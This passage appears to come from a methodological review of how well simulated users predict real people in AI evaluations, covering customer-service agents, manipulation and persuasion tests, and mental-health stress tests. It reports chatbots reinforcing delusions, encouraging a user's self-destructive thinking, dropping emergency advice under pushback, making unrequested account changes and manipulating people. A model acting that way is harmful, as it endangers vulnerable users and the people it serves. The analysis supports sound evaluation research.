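Two of the levels account for more than half of that error. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the American participants on tasks it had never passed with the simulated customer, and with only 39.0 per cent on tasks it had passed in three runs out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones.

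Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulated customer. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of failing five runs in a row. The task then counts in the study as never passed, and any later test, whether with people or simulated users, will probably make it look easier. Because of the same effect, known as regression to the mean, tasks with the highest pass rates tend to look harder when retested.

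To estimate its size, suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. A task with k passes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Passes in five simulated runs | Recorded rate | Expected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

Even a perfect simulated customer would have a calibration error of 8.6 points from regression alone, which is the average gap between the last two columns. The expected error rises to about 11 points when only three tasks are drawn at each level and tested on a limited number of people. The regression part depends on the assumed spread of pass rates. It would be about 5 points if most tasks were nearly always passed or nearly always failed, and about 12 if most were fairly easy.

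The measured error of 15.1 is only weak evidence that simulated customers are badly calibrated for Americans in general. Regression to the mean explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks but little of the gap at 60 per cent, where it predicts a shift of only three points. But the result at 60 per cent is based on three tasks, so one unusual task could change it substantially. The team could have avoided regression to the mean by choosing tasks with one set of five runs and taking the simulated pass rates from a second set.

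The same noise affects an experiment with politeness. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly, ran the 18 tasks again and found that 11 had moved to a different level of difficulty. They take this as a sign that the estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But under the even spread assumed above, repeating the five runs with the same prompt would also move about 11 tasks. Calibration error went up for some groups and down for others, and these changes may also be largely due to chance.

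### Differences between groups of users

The comparison between groups of people is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the simulated runs sorted the tasks. In the United States, the study compared White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English with Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

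| Participants in the United States | Pass rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The 11.2-point gap between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at almost 19 points. Only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group took part, so the exact figure is uncertain.

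For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated pass rate of 50 per cent is almost exactly right overall, and the calibration error is about what a perfect simulated customer would produce. For AAVE speakers, the simulated rate is more than 10 points too high. A developer who tested only with this simulated customer would not notice that the agent fails AAVE speakers more often.

The study doesn't establish why the agent's success differed between the groups, and it can't separate the effects of race and dialect because the groups differ in both. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0 per cent of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2 per cent for the other group. It might have misunderstood their messages, or the participants might have read the written task instructions differently. The two groups' conversations were similar on simple measures.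 People in both wrote 12 to 13 words per message and used polite expressions in 19 to 20 per cent of messages. An index built on such measures could therefore give a simulated customer nearly the same score for both groups, despite the difference in the agent's success.

Differences between countries were smaller. Participants outside the United States were all aged 18 to 34, and pass rates for that age group ranged from 41.0 to 49.2 per cent across the country and dialect groups. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were worse substitutes for speakers of AAVE and Indian English than for other groups. They also report that tests with simulated customers overestimated success on the easiest tasks in every country, but regression to the mean would also produce that result.

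Giving the simulated customer a local name and home city did not consistently reduce the calibration error, which fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. With so few tasks and runs, these shifts could also be chance, and they are not evidence that a name and a city make a language model behave like a typical customer from Mumbai or Nairobi.

### From task success to safety

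Both studies measure whether an agent completed a task, but not what happened when it failed. An agent that fails to exchange a thermostat gets the same zero as one that cancels somebody's whole order. To draw conclusions about safety, a tester would have to count the harmful failures separately.

In Seshadri and colleagues' breakdown of errors, the agent did something beyond the required actions in 5.6 per cent of conversations with simulated users, compared with 7.6 to 13.3 per cent of conversations with people, depending on the group. This might mean that tests with simulated users miss some unwanted actions. But 5.6 per cent is only about five conversations out of 90, and the human participants may have asked for some of the extra actions by mistake.

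Early disclosure may also matter more for safety than for the pass rate. One simulated customer in Jain and Sandhu's study opened by giving a name and phone number the agent had not yet asked for. The agent can pass that task without showing whether it would check the caller's identity. Across all successful conversations, agents made about one fewer tool call on average when the customer volunteered too much. A test of whether an agent protects accounts from strangers would need a customer who withholds these details or gives false ones.

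A higher pass rate with simulated customers doesn't show whether a safety score would be too high or too low. An uncooperative customer can make a task harder to complete, but can also stop the agent from making a mistake. In one airline task in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the agent told the simulated customer that a reservation didn't match the trip they had described. The simulated customer apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway, and it did. The person playing the same customer refused to confirm the changes and repeated "Wrong reservation".

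## Whether simulated people refuse and change their minds as real people do

To judge whether a chatbot manipulated someone, a tester has to know how that person responded, whereas a program can check whether an agent changed the right booking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever an AI tries to get round a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails, while outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour then change to their disadvantage. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, because it bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

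The outcome of a test with a simulated person depends on how the tester sets that person up. In Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, which OpenAI originally developed, the tested model plays a con artist and another model plays a "mark" with $100. The tester can make the mark balanced, guarded or generous. A guarded mark has instructions not to give money away for any reason, and a generous one aims to give it away as soon as possible. By default, neither side can withdraw from the conversation.

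Real people decide for themselves whether to pay and how much. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this scenario with human participants and compared it with an appeal for Save the Children. The odds of paying the con artist were 0.15 times the odds of donating to the charity. If half of people gave to the charity, about 13 per cent would pay the con artist. Those who did pay gave $43 or $61 on average, depending on their group. The study paid participants $12 an hour, so they were presumably not spending their own money.

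A test can avoid this problem by scoring only what the AI does. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulated user in the conversation but counts only the tested model's attempts to persuade, partly because researchers dispute whether language models change their beliefs as people do. This is a reasonable measure of process harm, but it doesn't replace measuring outcomes. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. A benchmark such as *CogManip* (2026), which gives its simulated users psychological vulnerabilities, therefore depends on how those users react, and the paper acknowledges that they may not resist as real people do.

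### Customers who could say no

Decision fidelity is how closely a simulated population reproduces the choices, refusals and withdrawals of real people. Chen introduced the term because comparisons on tests such as τ-bench can't measure decision fidelity. The real people in those comparisons are assigned a goal, just as the simulated customers are.

Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking company and parents looking for a partner for their child. The company disclosed that the agent was an AI. A verified payment followed in 793 of them. Chen took 193 of the conversations with a payment and 181 without one, and cut each one off after about 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the parent's messages. At each of these points, a language model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message.

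A labelling model then sorted both this message and the parent's real one into five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The difference is

bias = simulated stage − real stage

so a bias of +1 means that the simulated parent seems one stage closer to buying. Because both messages follow the same history and have the same labeller, a tendency to read too much interest into a particular conversation cancels out.

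The average bias was +0.40 for parents who never paid and +0.09 for those who paid. In one case, a real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated one asked "How much?" The table shows the two stages that changed most clearly.

| Share of messages | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

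Among the non-buyers, the simulator mostly turned reluctance into interest. It did not add purchases, and 4.3 per cent of their messages were at the deciding stage in both versions.

The table shows that the simulated buyers deliberated too much and that errors in both directions partly cancel out in their small average bias, although Chen describes them as almost exactly right. They were 0.20 of a stage too keen at the first stop and 0.28 at the second, but 0.20 not keen enough at the third, when the real buyers were close to paying. When a model from another company labelled a subset of the conversations, the simulated buyers' average bias was +0.20.

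How closely the simulated parents matched real ones depended on what the agent had just done, which is the most important result for tests of pressure. After a sales pitch, 45 per cent of real parents were considering the purchase, compared with 75 per cent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4 and 5 per cent. When the agent pushed the parent to close the deal, 19 per cent of real replies showed resistance, compared with 11 per cent of simulated ones. A test with these simulated parents would exaggerate the effect of a model that pitches hard but be roughly accurate for one that asks questions, so it could rank the two models wrongly.

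*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* can't compare how often real and simulated people leave, despite its title. Chen stopped the conversations only at points where the real parent went on to write another message, so the comparison omits the moments when a parent fell silent. The simulated parents also wrote only one message before the next comparison started again from the real history. They might drift further from real behaviour if they continued. As a rough illustration, if every resisting message ended the conversation, 31 per cent of the real non-buyers would still be talking after four messages, compared with 56 per cent of the simulated ones, who would then hear more pitches.

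### Telling the simulator it may lose interest

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulated parent that it doesn't have to be interested. Chen tried this with instructions that real parents may stall, change the subject or not answer. The table shows the resulting bias. Its last column weights non-buyers (72 per cent) and buyers (28 per cent) by their shares of all the company's conversations.

| Simulated parent | Non-buyers | Buyers | Weighted average |
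|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

The instruction almost removed the average error, but the gap between the groups only fell from 0.30 to 0.29 because the simulated buyers had become too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, and that the model can simulate uninterested customers but can't correctly identify which customers should be uninterested.

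That conclusion may be too harsh, because it relies on sorting customers by a decision they hadn't yet made. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how judging forecasts only on cases with extreme outcomes makes even the most skilful forecasts look bad if the outcomes are hard to predict. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) extends the warning to sorting forecasts by outcome in any way.

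A simple example shows how this could affect the sales study. Suppose that after a certain history, half of all customers resist and half consider buying, and that 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second eventually pay. A perfect simulator would also resist half the time, so its average stage would be 1.5. Real buyers would average 2.25 and real non-buyers only 1.0, because non-buyers are more likely than buyers to have just resisted. The perfect simulator would therefore have a bias of −0.75 for buyers and +0.5 for non-buyers.

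The simulator with the extra instruction has the same pattern on a smaller scale, and its weighted average is within about 0.1 of zero. It may be much better than the gap suggests, but it could also be resisting at the wrong moments, which would leave the average just as good. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* recommends grouping cases by the prediction. A tester could do that here by taking all the moments at which the simulator resisted and counting how often the real customers did too.

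The same objection applies to the finding that the gap between the groups grew from 0.05 at the first stop to 0.71 at the third. Chen's explanation is that real non-buyers lose interest and simulated ones don't. But a customer's last messages are also most closely tied to the outcome, so sorting by outcome distorts the comparison most at that point.

Sorting doesn't explain why the simulators without the instruction were about 0.3 of a stage too keen overall, or why they reacted so favourably to a pitch. These two results are still the study's best evidence of a real flaw in the simulators, though they come from one author and one company, and no person has checked the labels. The customers were Chinese parents negotiating for their children, and these parents may refuse more indirectly than customers elsewhere. Chen accepts that the claim that errors are concentrated among non-buyers still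 needs replication.

### Following a belief through a conversation

A customer's messages show how interested they appear, not what they believe. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people what they believed. Participants rated their agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, then rated it again after each message from GPT-5, which argued for the opposite side. The 255 participants each completed one conversation, but they were spread over five groups of 9 to 106 people.

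Of the 84 people whose beliefs the team traced in most detail, 44 hardly changed their views. The other 40 shifted by about 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. A simulated population in which everyone shifts by the overall average would resemble neither group.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared three simulated targets of persuasion. Two are ordinary language models that play the target, one of which is given a description of how the relevant beliefs connect. The third keeps its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements with probabilities and rules for how each affects the others. For instance, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans might support the belief that social media make people stupid.

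For every message it receives, this third target goes through three steps. A language model first splits the message into separate arguments and rates their direction, relevance and style. A fixed rule then adjusts the beliefs they bear on, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. For an argument in favour of a belief, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (1 + force × direction)

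where the force depends on the argument's relevance and on how strongly its style appeals to this particular target. With a force of 0.5 and a direction of 0.8, a belief held with 30 per cent probability rises to 37.5 per cent.

GPT-5.4 rated how human each target's conversation and changes of belief looked, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian network scored 81.3, real people 80.0, and the two plain language models 64.7 and 64.2. The judge evidently detected something unnatural in the plain models, but no human judges checked its scores. The paper also reports 50 conversations for each kind of target, although the human group it names as the source contains only 32.

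The targets differ much less when compared on the beliefs themselves. Moore, Goodman and colleagues started each simulated target with a real participant's beliefs and measured how far it ended up from the beliefs of another participant with a similar starting point. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian network and 0.145 for both plain models. Predicting one person from another gave an error of 0.151. A guess close to the average usually beats a guess based on a single other person, so the simulators' lower errors don't show that they are more humanlike than real people. The test covered one claim, and the team treats it as a pilot.

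The targets differed much more when the persuader was bad. The team replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The two plain models' beliefs shifted by an average of 8 and 10 points more with this program than with GPT-5, while the Bayesian network's shifted 7 points less. One plain model's support for government censorship of the internet started at 3 per cent and hardly changed when GPT-5 argued with it, but reached 92 per cent with the repeating program.

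The network's resistance is partly built in, because its rule gives little weight to a message without an argument. The team didn't try the repeating program on people, so any estimate of how far people would have moved is an assumption, though probably few would go from 3 to 92 per cent.

The choice of target also changed which persuader looked most dangerous. Moore, Goodman and colleagues ranked the repeating program alongside five current language models from different companies. The program came second with one plain target, first with the other, and last with the Bayesian network. No ranking based on real people exists for these six persuaders, so the study can't show that the network's order is correct. But a developer who used a plain target to measure or train a persuasive model could end up rewarding repetition.

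Plain targets also adopted some positions much more readily than others. One target's support for letting felons vote again rose from 1 to 93 per cent, but when it started at 99 per cent and the persuader argued against, it didn't change. Someone who tested only one side of each question could mistake this for a difference in the persuader's skill.

### Forum posters who changed their minds

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion for others to challenge and mark any reply that changes their view. These posts provide records of persuasion outside experiments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had persuaded the poster. Eight language models then took the poster's role, read one reply at a time and stated whether it had changed their view.

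The models' answers matched the posters' only 54 to 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The models agreed with each other more, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.55, so they seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from the posters'.

Part of this disagreement may come from the task. The models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written. Chen, Chen and Li didn't ask people to make the same judgements, so we don't know how well a human stranger would do. Some of the unmarked replies may also have helped change a poster's mind later in the discussion.

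The replies were chosen so that half of them had persuaded the poster. Four of the models were too easily persuaded overall and three were too resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of the replies, and GLM-4.7 accepted about 33 per cent. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted the correct share, 50 per cent, but gave the wrong answer for 44 per cent of the replies.

The wording of the task could reverse the error. When the models read the same posts and replies but predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight predicted too much resistance, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80 to about 20 per cent.

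Replies that introduced new words and ideas were more likely to persuade the posters but less likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 per cent of posters, compared with 24 per cent of the simulated ones. Only about 60 replies were purely emotional, so the size of that gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a test with simulated users could underestimate how well a chatbot manipulates people by appealing to their feelings, which is a common tactic.

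### Errors in both directions

The three studies don't show that simulated people are always too easy to persuade, so a tester can't assume that a manipulative model's measured success is an upper limit. The simulated parents were too interested in what the agent was selling, and the plain targets in the belief study gave in to mere repetition. In the forum study, however, the direction of the error depended on the model and on whether it spoke as the poster or about the poster.

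The results differ partly because the studies count different things as a response. The simulated parents mostly stayed in the conversation and asked about the price, but they were no more likely than real parents to buy in the next message. A model can therefore be too cooperative without being too easy to persuade. With the same simulated customer, tests that count payments may be off by a different amount than tests that count signs of interest.

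A rule-based bot provides the clearest case of too much resistance. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3 model try to steer a target towards one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. In the harder version, the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted. The table shows how often they succeeded.

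| Who they had to persuade | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A bot that follows fixed rules | 29% | 6% |
| People acting on assigned preferences | 34% | 51% |
| People acting on their own preferences | 37% | 43% |

A safety test that used only the bot would have made o3 look nearly harmless when it doesn't know its target's views. Against people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders. Its apparent lead over them is not statistically significant, since it played only 43 and 23 of those games, but its success rates were clearly above chance.

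Moore, Cooper and colleagues applied the bot's rules to the conversations in which people had assigned preferences. The people's own choices were never worse for them than the choices the rules produced, and were better in 19 per cent of games, so people were not simply more gullible than the bot. People said what they wanted to know without being asked, whereas the bot answered only direct questions. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its first choice, while people may have been willing to go along with the persuader.

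The error also depends on the persuader's tactic. Repetition alone persuades a plain language model but not a bot that responds only to relevant facts.

Experiments with real people can check such results only when the stakes are low. Causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, so Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to make small commitments of money after talking to the AI. Evidence of how people resist a scam that could cost them their savings, or a chatbot's influence during a crisis, has to come from records of past cases.

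## Safety tests with simulated users in distress

Experiments on people in a suicidal crisis face the strictest ethical limits, because a chatbot might make the crisis worse. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, defend simulation partly because many of these experiments would be unethical or infeasible with real people. Experts can play the vulnerable user instead, but this takes a lot of work and they may reuse the same few strategies. Forecasts from recorded traffic use real people's messages, but they end before the distressed person answers the new model.

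### What four tests found

SIM-VAIL, the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or playing down symptoms. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users through the auditing tool Petri. The model was instructed to stay in character while trying to provoke a safety failure, and it could stop once it succeeded.

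Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole. At least 518 of the conversations contained a reply that scored 7 or more. Scores were highest with users vulnerable to psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. The main finding is that ordinary supportive behaviour can cause harm, because validation that comforts many people can strengthen the suspicions of someone who believes that strangers are sending them signals.

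*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a delusion by running each of 30 personas with and without the delusional belief. The personas draw on 40 publicly reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Over 16 turns, the user moves from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to four turns that include self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt others. Varying the length of the earlier stages across three schedules made no detectable difference to the average results.

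Across 4,200 conversations with six models, the weaker models' responses depended heavily on whether the simulated user had a delusion. In the last stage, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards help in 37.2 per cent of turns without a delusion and 8.3 per cent with one. It could still detect the distress, since every model, when asked to assess it, rated the user as moderately distressed in at least 88 per cent of the final turns with a delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusional content in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, compared with 41 to 61 per cent for the four open models.

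In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary how a simulated teenager reacts to a chatbot in 106 scenarios written by clinicians. When the chatbot asks about something the teenager hasn't disclosed, offers outside help or refuses a request, the team copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply. The teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and decline in another. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

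The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the safety checks. The rate fell to 24.9 per cent when a system prompt told them that the user was a teenager and how to respond safely. Without that prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis, medication advice and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. Failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined outside help.

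In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) try to model what causes such reactions. Their simulator represents a person as a network of events, thoughts, feelings, behaviours and bodily sensations. For example, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse. One language model builds the network from a profile and another plays the person. Some links stay hidden until something in the conversation triggers them. During training, the first model tries to reconstruct the network from the finished conversation, and the training favours conversations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

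The safety test used 42 of these simulated users and three chatbots. It began with a long earlier conversation already in place. GPT-4o had the highest average risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. When one user told GPT-4o that his old self was like a chrysalis that had to dissolve, the chatbot encouraged him to "take that step".

### One failure and a failure rate

One credible case is enough to show that GPT-4o can encourage a user's self-destructive thinking, just as one is enough to show that a robot has a fault. A clinician can judge whether a real person could plausibly write the messages in the chrysalis conversation.

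How often GPT-4o does this with real users is a different claim. The rate depends on who talks to the chatbot as well as on how it treats each of them:

failure rate = Σ w × f

where w is the share of conversations that come from each kind of user and f is how often the chatbot fails with that kind. SIM-VAIL gives its 30 profiles equal weight, so 40 per cent of its conversations are with users vulnerable to psychosis or mania. Suppose a chatbot fails in 60 per cent of those conversations and 10 per cent of the others. Its average in the test is 30 per cent. If only 5 per cent of real conversations came from the first group, the true rate would be 12.5 per cent, even with every simulated user behaving perfectly realistically.

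Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". The simulated users in the other tests aren't representative either. Aquilina and colleagues started from cases in which a chatbot had already reinforced a delusion. That makes sense for studying this failure, but it leaves out everyone whose conversation went well. Mock and colleagues' scenarios cover situations that clinicians considered important, regardless of how common they are.

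The value of f can also be wrong. In another experiment, SIM-VAIL took the user's message just before the first seriously concerning reply, replaced it with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning than those to the unchanged message. This is good evidence that the chatbots respond to what the user says, so a simulated user who words things more provocatively than real people do will produce too many failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to provoke failures.

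SAFE-Teen's branches show what follows when a simulated teenager pushes back, declines help or accepts it, but the designers chose how many conversations would contain each reaction. Nobody has measured how often real teenagers react in these ways. If every simulated teenager declined outside help, emotional dependence failures would be 17.6 points higher than if they all accepted it.

The headline figure of 43.3 per cent also depends on a counting rule. A chatbot fails a check in a scenario if it fails in any of that scenario's versions, which average about nine. This rule is useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting figure is not the chance that a given conversation goes wrong. A chatbot that failed independently in 6 per cent of conversations would fail in at least one of nine versions 43 per cent of the time. The real versions share much of their history, so the rule inflates the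 figure by less than this. Where the team compared accepting help with declining it, the failure rates over all checks were 19.9 and 23.7 per cent.

### What the clinicians judged

All four teams had people with clinical training check the simulated users, but they asked them to judge different things.

| Test | Who checked | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | 27 doctors | Single user messages, shown with the chatbot's reply | Average realism of 4.15 out of 5 |
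| Lost in Delusion | Two raters trained in clinical psychology | The distress and delusion in a sample of messages | Agreement with the intended labels of 0.81 for distress and 0.57 for delusion |
| SAFE-Teen | Four clinicians | Ten whole conversations, half of them with the simulator later chosen | That simulator was "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in 5 |
| SimAI | 30 mental health professionals and trainees | Their own 15-minute interviews with the simulator | Average authenticity of 4.60 out of 5 |

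None of these checks compared the simulated messages with real ones. The check in Lost in Delusion tested whether the messages expressed the intended distress and delusion, not whether they were realistic. Its two figures are kappas, like those in the forum study. A co-author with clinical training had reviewed the personas for plausibility, but Aquilina and colleagues describe the resulting messages as "stylised" compared with real chats.

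The SIM-VAIL doctors were asked whether they could imagine a real person saying what the simulated user said to a chatbot, which is close to the first claim. They chose "reads as genuine" in 44 per cent of their 488 ratings and "broadly plausible" in 36 per cent. The sample included exchanges from every level of concern, so the ratings also cover messages that led to harmful replies. But the doctors didn't see how a user behaved over a whole conversation, and none of the ten who reported a specialty was a psychiatrist.

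The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that these ratings were added after the first round of reviews, when the editors asked for a broader human assessment of realism. A reviewer who had criticised the study for relying entirely on simulation then called the new evidence "powerful". Another had objected that the profiles reduce each condition to its "core features", whereas real presentations vary with gender, ethnicity and education. The ratings can't settle that objection because each one covers a single message.

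SAFE-Teen used clinicians' ratings to choose between two candidate simulators, and the chosen one received three more "very realistic" ratings than the other. Clinicians also rated how realistic the simulated teenager was in 30 conversations while checking the automated judge. No adolescents took part, though they might notice unrealistic wording that an adult would miss.

SimAI had the most demanding procedure, because each participant wrote a patient profile and then interviewed four simulators playing that patient. SimAI ranked first for authenticity but scored only 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best rival. The profiles described patients with depression, anxiety, trauma, suicidal thoughts or obsessive–compulsive disorder, but none had psychosis as the main condition, and the safety test was about psychosis associated with AI use. The high ratings are therefore weak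 evidence of how realistic the simulated users in that test were.

### Believable patients who are too alike

The simulated messages' average rating of 4.15 is hard to interpret because the doctors didn't rate genuine messages for comparison. If genuine messages had averaged 4.2, the simulated ones would be nearly indistinguishable from them, whereas an average of 4.9 would mean the doctors noticed a difference. Including genuine messages would show which is true, but not whether the simulated users as a group resemble real ones.

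*The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models fill in standard symptom questionnaires as patients and compared them with real people who had the same total score. On a questionnaire about how often someone has each of nine symptoms of depression, real people with high totals answered "not at all" 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while the models did so at most 4.5 per cent of the time. Across the questionnaires, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients with the same total.

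The paper's explanation is that a model told only to be severely depressed gives every symptom the level typical of severe depression. One real patient might sleep badly and lose interest in everything but have no trouble concentrating, while another might have the reverse pattern. A clinician shown a single simulated patient has no reason to call it unrealistic, because some real people do have every symptom. The clinician would have to compare many simulated patients to see that their symptoms vary too little.

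Good clinical ratings don't rule out the possibility that simulated patients' answers vary too little. In *TalkDep* (2025), two clinical psychologists rated 12 simulated patients with depression at 3.92 out of 5 on average. *The Average Patient* found too little variation in the answers of the same 12 personas, though it didn't use TalkDep's system for conducting the dialogue.

Human actors might imitate patients more accurately than models do. *The Average Patient* also analysed a study in which students pretended to have post-traumatic symptoms for money. The students chose "not at all" about 10 per cent less often than real patients with matching total scores, whereas every model chose it at least 63 per cent less often. Only 39 students were pretending, but the difference from the models is large.

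Too little variety among simulated users can substantially change a test's result. When an AI agent for assessing depression interviewed simulated patients given only a severity level, it placed about a quarter of them in the intended severity band. When the patients had real symptom profiles, it placed about half correctly. The patients in the first group also had almost every symptom, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would recognise that one was absent. These results don't show how large the error would be in SIM-VAIL's safety scores, because those scores measure something different and SIM-VAIL's profiles contain much more than a severity level.

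*Feel the Difference?* (2025) offers weaker evidence of the same problem. It compares how positive clients' language is over the course of real and artificial therapy sessions. The paper emphasises that the correlation between real and artificial clients is only 0.014, but the correlation between real clients is only 0.015, so this doesn't show that the artificial ones are unrealistic. The correlation of 0.215 between artificial clients is more telling, because it suggests that they resemble each other more than real people do.

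A high overall rating can also hide weaknesses in the reactions that matter most for safety. In *PatientAct* (2026), raters compared a new simulator of therapy clients with earlier ones over 80 conversations. The earlier simulators were fairly good at staying in character and expressing suitable emotions, but were further behind the new one in how gradually they disclosed information and how believably they resisted the therapist. SAFE-Teen's results suggest that resistance can change whether a chatbot fails.

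How realistic a simulated person seems may depend on the system they are talking to. Clinical psychologists gave the simulated patients in *DIPSY* (2026) average scores of 4.46 to 4.65 out of 5 for conversation realism, and agreed closely with each other. But the team had left out conversations with two of the interviewing models, which tended to repeat their questions and make the patient deny the same symptom repeatedly. Leaving these out was fair to the simulator, but a safety test needs simulated people who remain believable when the chatbot performs badly.

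A simulated patient may seem realistic but not match the type of patient it was meant to play. Nine people with experience or knowledge of treating addiction rated the simulated patients in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) above the midpoint for realism. Some of the raters noticed patients who were supposed to be ready to change but sounded hopeless in the session. Real patients can sound like that too, but a tester would record any failure by the AI under the wrong type of patient.

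Clinicians' ratings can show that a certain kind of user could exist, but not how common such users are or how often they react in each way.

### The designers' reply

The designers can answer that they were not trying to estimate a rate. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they built their profiles to stress-test chatbots over a clinically meaningful range of inputs, rather than to reproduce the variety of real patients faithfully. The University of Oxford also presents SIM-VAIL as a framework for stress-testing. On this view, a simulated user who presses hard for a harmful answer serves the same purpose as a simulated pedestrian who never yields. If a chatbot urges one believable user to act on a dangerous idea, its developer has a reason to fix it before knowing how many people are affected.

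This is a good defence of the method, but it limits how readers can use the numbers. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" and argue that even a modest floor per conversation matters when millions of people use chatbots. Their tests set a floor on the variety of failures, since other users might reveal further kinds. But the failure rate they measured isn't a floor, because ordinary users, who aren't trying to make the chatbot fail, could encounter fewer failures per conversation.

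Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, at least when one of them does well with every kind of user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had consistently low scores across SIM-VAIL's profiles, so weighting the profiles differently would hardly change its average. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models did well with some profiles and badly with others, so their ranking could depend on the weights.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, which might have favoured it. With GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that score came from tests with the original user and judge.

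*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. The local experts who operate the chatbots compared the simulated users with samples of earlier conversations with real users, and the team revised the simulated users until the experts considered them representative. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding any new information. One agreed with a simulated pregnant user that her vaginal bleeding was "not a problem".

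This is stronger evidence that real users could trigger the failure, because the experts had real conversations to compare with. But it is still the judgement of people involved in the project, whose lead authors work for the company behind the test. The team also deliberately added many adversarial and unusual cases, so the results don't show how many of the three services' users would receive such advice.

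## When the tested model can tell the user is simulated

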